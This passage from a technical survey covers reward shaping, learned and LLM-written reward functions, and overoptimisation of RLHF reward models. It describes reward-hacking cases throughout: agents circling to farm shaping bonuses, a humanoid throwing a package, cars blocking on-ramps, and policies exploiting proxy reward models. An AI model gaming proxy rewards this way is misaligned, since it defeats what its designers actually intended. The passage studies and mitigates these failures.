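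*Learning In-Context Decision Making with Synthetic MDPs* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trained agents on eight families of random processes, including bandits and continuous MDPs. These agents performed about as well as agents trained on data from real environments. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnyMDP, which generates such tasks in large numbers. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) first trained a network to predict transitions in a random MDP, then trained it on recordings of the actual task.

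Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, tested how far this carries over to physical robots. They trained a network on random MDPs, bandits and linear systems, in which the state drifts smoothly, then gave it about 1,000 recorded states and actions from a robot or vehicle and had it predict other actions from the same recording. It chose the right one of 64 possible actions about 17 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for guessing.

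Pre-training on the linear systems alone worked as well on the real-robot data as pre-training on all three generators, so the network probably benefited from learning that states change smoothly rather than from learning to plan ahead. In simulation, a network trained on three of the actual tasks was much more accurate on those tasks than the pre-trained network (83 percent against 55), but less accurate on tasks neither had seen (27 percent against 61). These results are for predicting what existing controllers did, not for controlling a robot. On some robot datasets, a network trained from scratch overtook the pre-trained one after only 1,000 to 5,000 samples.

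## Reward networks that reshape the reward

A reward network changes only the reward and keeps the real task's dynamics, whereas synthetic environments, bandits and random decision processes replace them. The agent still trains in the real environment, and the changed reward is meant to help it learn more from each step.

Many tasks give so little reward that a new agent has almost nothing to learn from. For example, an agent that has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal may never do all three by chance. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping.

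### The bicycle that went in circles

Adding a shaping reward can change which policy is best. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account of the first experiments, in which they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

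Klassen works through a smaller version, in which an agent moves along a row of states, receiving −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth forever collects unlimited reward, more than any route to the goal would give.

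The solution is to subtract the 3 when the agent moves back. A round trip then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this solution. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

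F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, write out a short proof that this leaves the best policies unchanged. Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … and collects rewards R₁, R₂, R₃, … Its return with shaping is

G′ = [R₁ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[R₂ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[R₃ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

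The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The terms with Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, and so do all the later ones. This is called a telescoping sum. It leaves only the original return and the first potential:

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The policy has no influence on Φ(s₀), because s₀ is where the agent starts. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's expected return from s₀ by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. The proof assumes that γ is below 1, that the agent learns with the same γ as the shaping term, and that the potentials are bounded.

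If an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not cancel. Designers can remove it by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, any other change to the reward except rescaling it can make a worse policy look best.

### A plain bonus compared with a potential

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, γ is 0.99, and Φ is 1.5 in one state and 0 everywhere else. If the designer adds Φ(s′) as a bonus, each step the agent stays in that state gives −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, so staying forever gives a discounted return of 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. If the bonus is instead the potential form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), each step there gives −1 + 0.99 × 1.5 − 1.5 = −1.015.

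The table compares two policies that start in this state. One stays forever, and the other walks to the goal in 10 steps, which ends the episode.

| Policy | No shaping | Bonus Φ(s′) | Potential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay forever | −100 | 50 | −101.5 |
| Walk to the goal | −9.6 | −9.6 | −11.1 |

The plain bonus makes staying the better policy. The potential-based form lowers the returns of both policies by 1.5, so walking to the goal remains better by about 90.

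### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds one. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial value estimates, so the potential acts as a first guess that later experience can correct.

The ideal potential for a state is the best return achievable from it. In the row of three squares used earlier to explain bandits, these returns are 8.1, 9 and 10. With these potentials, every move to the right earns 0, while moves to the left earn −0.81, −1.71 and −1.9, so the agent can tell which move is better after a single step. As with the rewards in those bandits, calculating the exact numbers requires solving the task first, so designers use estimates. For a grid where each move succeeds 80 percent of the time,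 Ng and colleagues estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

Devlin and Kudenko tested helpful and misleading shaping rewards in a game for two learning agents. The agents earn 10 if they coordinate and −10 if they fail to, and the first agent can instead choose a safe option worth 9. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate 72 percent of the time. A helpful potential raised this to 100 percent. With a potential that favoured failed coordination, they never learned to coordinate and took the safe 9 instead. When Devlin and Kudenko used plain bonuses, including 30 for entering the failure state, the agents learned to fail, earning −10 from the game itself rather than the 9 they earned with the bad potential.

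### Four kinds of reward network

Ferreira and colleagues made Φ a small neural network and trained its weights with the evolutionary search they had used for synthetic environments. They compared four ways of turning the network's output into a reward, where r is the real reward.

| Variant | Reward the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Additive potential | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Exclusive potential | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
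| Additive non-potential | r + Φ(s′) |
| Exclusive non-potential | Φ(s′) |

Ng and colleagues' guarantee applies only to the additive potential variant. Even for that variant, it may not hold exactly, because Φ need not be zero in final states. Ferreira and colleagues included the other variants because a less constrained network might find better rewards.

The exclusive potential variant should be weak because its rewards telescope. Without r, the return is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on when and where the episode ends. That can be enough when the agent has to reach a goal or avoid a fall. But a HalfCheetah episode runs for 1,000 steps, so at γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.00004, and the agent has almost no reason to prefer one way of running to another.

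The outer loop also has a different objective. Agents trained with a reward network use the real environment for every step, so Ferreira and colleagues wanted training to be short. The search minimises

n_tr + w_sol × max(0, C_sol − C_fin)

Here n_tr is the number of training steps, C_sol is the return at which the task counts as solved, C_fin is the agent's return at the end of training, and w_sol is a weight, set to 100. On CartPole, C_sol is 195. An agent that solves the task after 5,000 steps gets a score of 5,000. One that runs out of episodes after 3,000 steps with a return of 150 gets 3,000 + 100 × 45 = 7,500, which is worse.

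For the non-potential variants, this test on the real task is the only safeguard against harmful bonuses.

### Results on four tasks

Ferreira and colleagues ran the search for 50 rounds, with 16 candidates in each round. They then used the finished networks to train new agents, some with the same algorithm as in the search and some with another.

| Task | Solved at | Algorithm in the search | Other algorithm tested |
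|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | −20 | Q-learning | SARSA |
| CartPole | 195 | DDQN | Dueling DDQN |
| MountainCar (continuous version) | 90 | TD3 | PPO |
| HalfCheetah | 3,000 | TD3 | PPO |

In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid, losing 1 point per move and 100 points if it steps off the cliff between the start and the goal.

On every task, at least one variant trained agents significantly faster than the methods without a reward network. Those methods included one that adds a curiosity bonus for actions whose effects the agent predicts badly. The additive non-potential variant often did best and never failed completely. The additive potential variant was a reasonable default, but it often did no better than the real reward alone. The exclusive potential variant was more likely to fail, as one might expect from the telescoping sum.

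Ferreira and colleagues argue that the additive non-potential variant amounts to potential-based shaping with γ = 1, which might help on long tasks with few rewards. This seems wrong, because setting γ to 1 gives Φ(s′) − Φ(s), not Φ(s′). In the earlier example, an agent that stays would receive −1 per step under shaping with γ = 1, but +0.5 with the plain bonus. A simpler explanation is that the outer loop had already rejected the harmful bonuses, so the extra freedom did little damage.

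The learned rewards for Cliff Walking fit this explanation. Averaged over 50 networks, the additive non-potential variant gave high rewards along the shortest path to the goal. The additive potential variant rewarded moves down towards the row beside the cliff and gave low rewards for moves away from it, so the agent had fewer squares to explore. The exclusive potential variant's high rewards were scattered almost at random.

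Ferreira and colleagues also used the networks to train agents with a different algorithm. Both additive variants gave significant speed-ups on Cliff Walking and CartPole, a moderate speed-up on MountainCar, and higher final returns on HalfCheetah. But with some variants on Cliff Walking and CartPole, the agents first learned a good policy, which then got worse as training continued. The researchers do not know why, and recommend stopping training early.

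One possible cause of a decline is that the objective measures how fast an agent solves the task, but not whether it keeps performing well afterwards. A reward that is not potential-based can have a different best policy from the real reward. An agent trained on it might pass through a policy that is good on the real task before reaching the one its own reward favours, which would be an instance of Goodhart's law. This is conjecture, and it would not explain a decline under a variant that preserves the best policy.

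Reward networks were easier to evolve than full synthetic environments and overfitted less. Search settings that worked well on one task also worked well on others. The search also succeeded on HalfCheetah, where synthetic environments had failed, though it took about 28 hours.

### Why HalfCheetah agents stopped at 3,000

On HalfCheetah, the two non-potential variants trained good agents fastest, but the agents' returns levelled off at about 3,000, the threshold Ferreira and colleagues had chosen for solving the task.

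The objective explains the coincidence, because once C_fin reaches 3,000, max(0, C_sol − C_fin) is zero and only the number of training steps still matters. A network that takes an agent to 3,000 in 50,000 steps ranks above one that takes it to 6,000 in 60,000 steps. The search therefore did not select for rewards that encourage faster running once agents reach 3,000, and could even favour rewards that limit running speed if they speed up early learning.

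With an exact potential, the policy that earns reward fastest in the real environment would still be the best one under the shaped reward, so agents would have an incentive to keep improving. Using Φ(s′) alone does not guarantee this.

Ferreira and colleagues also tried scoring each network by the area under the agent's learning curve, a score that keeps rising with higher returns. The results were generally similar, though training was slightly slower in some cases. Maximising only the final return made training faster on CartPole but not on Cliff Walking.

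The HalfCheetah plateau was harmless, but Ferreira and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that proxies optimised purely for efficiency or effectiveness may produce agents that reach the objective by ignoring social and moral rules. They suggest optimising for several objectives at once. Their experiments did not test this, but the plateau shows that the outer loop can neglect whatever its objective leaves out.

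*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* also learns a reward in an outer loop, but limits the search to rewards close to one that engineers wrote by hand. This preserves some of the hand-written reward's reliability and makes the learned reward easier to interpret.

### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can write the reward as computer code instead. In Eureka, a system from 2023, the model reads the simulator's source code and a description of the task, then proposes several reward functions. The system trains an agent on each function, picks the best function, and gives the model statistics from training so that it can write improved versions. This process again has an inner and an outer loop, but the outer loop uses a language model's revisions rather than random changes to network weights. The resulting code is also much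 easier for people to read than a network's weights.

Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 percent, according to *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026). The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that Text2Reward, which can also use human feedback, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. Later systems changed how they search for rewards. *R^2E* (2026), for instance, gives the language model different roles instead of sampling all candidates in the same way. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) combined written rewards with feedback from people and a vision-language model. The resulting racing agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent.

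A single attempt is much less reliable. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. They then added up to three rounds of revision, each based on a short training run and warnings about likely faults. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which trained agents succeeded.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | After revision | Written by people |
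|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

One attempt greatly improved performance on the larger DoorKey task but reduced it on three of the others. The standard deviation between runs on that DoorKey task was 47 points, nearly all of it due to differences between the reward functions rather than chance in training. The mean of 58.3 therefore averages over some functions that worked and others that failed almost completely.

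One of the failures resembled the bicycle example. The model had added 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles to collect it, with a success rate of about 5 percent. Wang and colleagues note that nothing restricts the generated rewards to the potential form, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. A designer could instead ask the model to write Φ and calculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) automatically. The agent would then gain no extra reward by walking in circles, although a bad Φ could still slow learning.

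Other functions used the simulator's interface incorrectly, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. These errors disappeared when the prompt fully described the interface.

The reason revision helped is less clear. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the success rate and average reward, success on KeyCorridor was only 11.5 percent. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes raised it to 70.7 percent. The full method reached 86.7 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, the first attempt also received the list and a complete description of the interface. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between one attempt and revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from warning the model about known mistakes, which a designer can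 do before the first attempt.

The automatic warnings were also sometimes wrong. In a small test with three runs per setting, removing the warning for high reward with low success raised the KeyCorridor result from 71 to 100 percent, which suggests that the warning had prompted changes to rewards that were working.

### Reaching the goal in the wrong way

A reward function can produce a high success rate and still teach unwanted behaviour. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, tested Eureka on a simulated humanoid that was supposed to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. The humanoid threw the package instead. The simulator checked only whether the package arrived, so neither the success rate nor Eureka's training statistics revealed the problem.

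Lee and colleagues' system, Reward Design Agent, adds a vision-language model that scores videos of the trained agent on each part of the instruction. In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the package. The system then rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands, so the humanoid earned no reward for moving it without them.

Across four humanoid tasks, the new system's agents scored 0.70 out of 1 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for rewards written by people. The new system's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, Eureka scored 0.87 on both measures and the new system scored only slightly higher, so watching the videos mattered mainly on the longer tasks.

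GPT-4.1 scored how well the behaviour followed instructions, and the search used GPT-5. If the two models miss the same mistakes, the search could produce wrong behaviour that both rate as correct. Having people judge the videos would have been a stronger test.

Checking generated code on ordinary behaviour has a similar limitation. In *SEES* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol wrote functions that decide whether a robot has completed its task. On 900 recorded attempts, four measures of their agreement with the official checks ranged from 95.9 to 98.2 percent. But those attempts came from a policy that had not trained against the functions. A policy that does may find the rare cases where they are wrong, as the Doom agent did with its world model.

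A model can also score behaviour directly, without writing any code. In *Large Reward Models* (2026), robots learned to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that a vision-language model rated as progress. This is weighted imitation, not reinforcement learning, but it depends on the scorer in much the same way. With an untuned Qwen3-VL model as the scorer, success at taking a tissue out of a box rose from 8.3 to 95.0 percent, while success at opening a drawer fell from 46.7 to 18.3 percent. Scorers trained for the purpose improved success on all four tasks tested, including drawer opening, which rose to 61.7 percent.

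## Reward models learned from preferences and their overoptimisation

People often find it easier to say which of two results is better than to write a reward function. A reward model is trained on such comparisons to score any output. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the policy is a language model. The state is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y, so an episode lasts one step, as in Liesen and colleagues' bandits.

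### From pairwise judgements to a score

To collect the data, designers have the language model write two responses to each prompt and ask a person to pick the better one. The usual way to learn from these choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

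The reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the response's score. Equal scores give each of two responses a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the probability to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88 percent. Training lowers the average of −log P over the recorded choices, where P is the probability the model gave to the response that was chosen. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower.

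Only differences between scores matter. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt changes none of the predictions.

### Optimising a policy and measuring how far it moves

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the weights to raise the average score, usually with the PPO algorithm.

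Either way, the new policy π differs from the starting policy π₀. Researchers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the responses y that π writes

The divergence of π from π₀ is zero if the two are identical. If π keeps only a tenth of π₀'s responses (by probability), in their original proportions, each remaining response is ten times as likely as before, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). For best-of-n, the standard formula is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

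A reward model learns from responses that resemble the starting policy's, so its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away. Designers therefore often subtract a penalty and maximise

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL

The policy that maximises this is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ). With λ = 1, if one response scores 2 points higher than another, the policy's odds of producing it rather than the other are 7.4 times what they were under π₀. A smaller λ lets the policy move further from π₀.

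### The curves for gold reward

Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its score as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

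The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell, which is overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the methods and between reward models. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1.

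| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |
| All gains lost at d = | α/β | exp(α/β) |

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. At four times that divergence, the policy is no better than when it started. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the policy returns to its starting level at 7.4 times the divergence of the peak.

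Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near d = 0, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and β became smaller, so the gold score declined more gently. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size, and only β changed. Making the policy larger did not increase overoptimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

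The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given divergence, but it did not change the gold score at that divergence. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Plotting gold score against proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike.

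### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

Random errors in a proxy make the chosen response look better than it is, the same selection effect that Smith and Winkler described for business decisions. But they need not make it worse than the alternatives. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If a response's proxy score is z points above average, its gold score is on average

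z × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points above average. With equal variances, a response that looks 4 points better than average is really 2 points better, and one that looks 6 points better is really 3 points better. The gold score lags behind but never falls.

True reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse on the answers that optimisation favours. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data, for which the rule no longer holds.

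Their gold model also leaves out the error that arises when human judges prefer results that only appear to be what they want, as can happen in the robot-claw experiment. The gold model's scores define the true reward, so they cannot contain this error.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

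r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The loss then depends only on the policy, and ordinary supervised training can minimise it.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct alignment methods also overoptimise, even though there is no separate score to exploit. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods at seven penalty strengths each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. The models' win rate rose and then fell as they diverged further from their starting point. With weak penalties, the models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

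Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, which is fair if one allows for exceptions such as the largest model under IPO.

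Rafailov and colleagues also found that, within each model size, a better fit to the comparisons did not predict better summaries. As with Lambert and colleagues' world models, accuracy on recorded data was a poor predictor of the resulting behaviour.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but they found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simplified version of the problem.

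In their version, there is a large stock of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs of responses, which somebody picked without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy ignores rewards, so it earns μ on average. A policy that uses the data and stays within a KL divergence of K can improve on this by at most

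σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any quantity f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under Q. Let P come from the new policy and Q from the starting policy, and let f = t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy, R is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, so the average of exp(f) is at most exp(t²σ²/2). Writing Δ for the gain,

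tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons mention at most 2M responses, of which on average no more than 2pM are admissible. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. The best a policy could do is to pick the top admissible response in the data. Let Z be that response's lead over μ, or zero if it has none. The exponential of a maximum is never more than the sum of the exponentials, which gives

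exp(t × average of Z) ≤ 1 + 2pM × exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing the best t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, 2pM is 600 and log 601 is 6.4, so the data limit the gain to 3.58σ. Increasing the divergence beyond 6.4 nats, or using best-of-n with more than about 1,600 responses, does not raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.17σ, and doubling it from 3.58σ would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

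Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset and proxy can come within a constant factor of the ceiling if p√(2M) is at least 4. At p = 0.001, that condition requires at least 8 million comparisons, so 3.58σ is an upper limit rather than a forecast.

As optimisation increases, the ceiling levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves fall. The proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder does no harm on average. A trained reward model also has systematic errors, which can turn the plateau into a decline.

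### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They also reweighted the responses by exp(r/λ), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

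The theory predicts that the peak score grows with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, under best-of-n, this curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. With error-free labels, the √(log M) curve explained between 97.0 and 99.2 percent for all proxies and both methods. When added noise changed about a third of the labels, it explained between 94.7 and 96.3 percent.

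These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which have similar shapes over this range of M. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when that proxy had noisy labels. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fit significantly better.

Each fit also had a free intercept and slope, so it tested the shape of the law but not the height of the ceiling. The test prompts and their responses did not appear in the training comparisons, so under a literal reading of the theory, the training data would be useless on them. The proxies succeeded because networks generalise from one response to similar ones, which the theory represents only through the single number p. The gold rewards were also not normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined.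 It is somewhat surprising that such a simple theory predicts the shape so well.

### When a proxy reward is safe to maximise

A designer might hope to avoid the whole problem with a proxy that is wrong only in harmless ways. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks the wrong way round, so that

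J_proxy(π₁) < J_proxy(π₂) but J_real(π₁) > J_real(π₂)

If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and no increase in proxy return can lower the real return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

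The second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time has a higher proxy return than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 versus 0), but a lower real return (0.5 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every finite MDP, if random policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same return or ranks all policies exactly as the real reward does. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these visit counts. If the proxy's direction differs from the real reward's, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy.

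For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy reward nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the visit counts of all the policies lie on one line. It also extends the theory to learned dynamics. On large sets of policies, exploitation of an imperfect world model is again essentially unavoidable in principle, but for finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable world model.

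Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never encounter either one. A hackable proxy can therefore still be usable, and the practical question is how far to optimise it.

### The geometry of a falling return, and when to stop

Karwowski and colleagues use the same visit counts to explain why the real return often rises before it falls. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces, and training moves through it roughly in the direction that increases the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and real rewards is less than 90 degrees, both returns rise at first. When training reaches a face, it has to turn and move along that face, and the new direction may lower the real return.

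A two-dimensional example shows how training on a proxy can first raise the real return and then lower it. Let x measure how informative a language model's answers are, up to a maximum of 1, and let y measure their padding, up to a maximum of 3. The proxy return is x + y and the real return is x − y/2. From x = y = 0, the proxy return rises fastest when both increase equally. At x = y = 1, the real return has risen to 0.5, but x has reached its maximum. Training then adds only padding until y = 3, which raises the proxy return from 2 to 4 and lowers the real return to −0.5.

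This picture suggests a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the real reward is at most θ. Training should stop when

(increase in proxy return) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the example, the proxy's vector (1, 1) has length 1.41 and the true angle is 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy return rises at a rate of 1.41 before the turn and 1 after it, so training stops at the turn, where the real return is the highest on its path. A designer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 40 degrees would use a threshold of 0.91 and train to the end.

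When Karwowski and colleagues applied the stopping rule with the correct angle to their random MDPs, it prevented the fall in every case. But it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall. The rule suits cases where avoiding a decline matters more than getting the best result. It is hard to apply to a language model because the visit counts cover an enormous number of possible responses.

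### Proxies that correlate with the real reward

An angle over all possible behaviour is hard to estimate, but designers can often check a proxy on ordinary behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require only that the proxy and the real reward correlate in the situations that policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the real return below that of the base policy.

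One test uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys when everybody drives normally. When the self-driving cars were trained to maximise average speed, they blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps stood still.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the real gain over the base policy. Let ρ be the correlation, and measure each gain in average reward per step, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy:

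real gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. To calculate it, divide the new policy's frequency of visiting each state-action pair by the base policy's, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1. With ρ = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the real gain is at least 1. If χ² is 25 instead, the lower bound falls to −1.25, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy.

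This suggests penalising χ² instead of the usual KL divergence. Making a response 1,000 times as likely counts as about 1,000 in χ² but only 6.9 in KL, so χ² penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily. The theorem concerns both the situations a policy reaches and the action it chooses in each. For example, in a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the actions but gradually moves the patient's glucose far out of the healthy range.

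The table gives the median real return over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions | Trained on real reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
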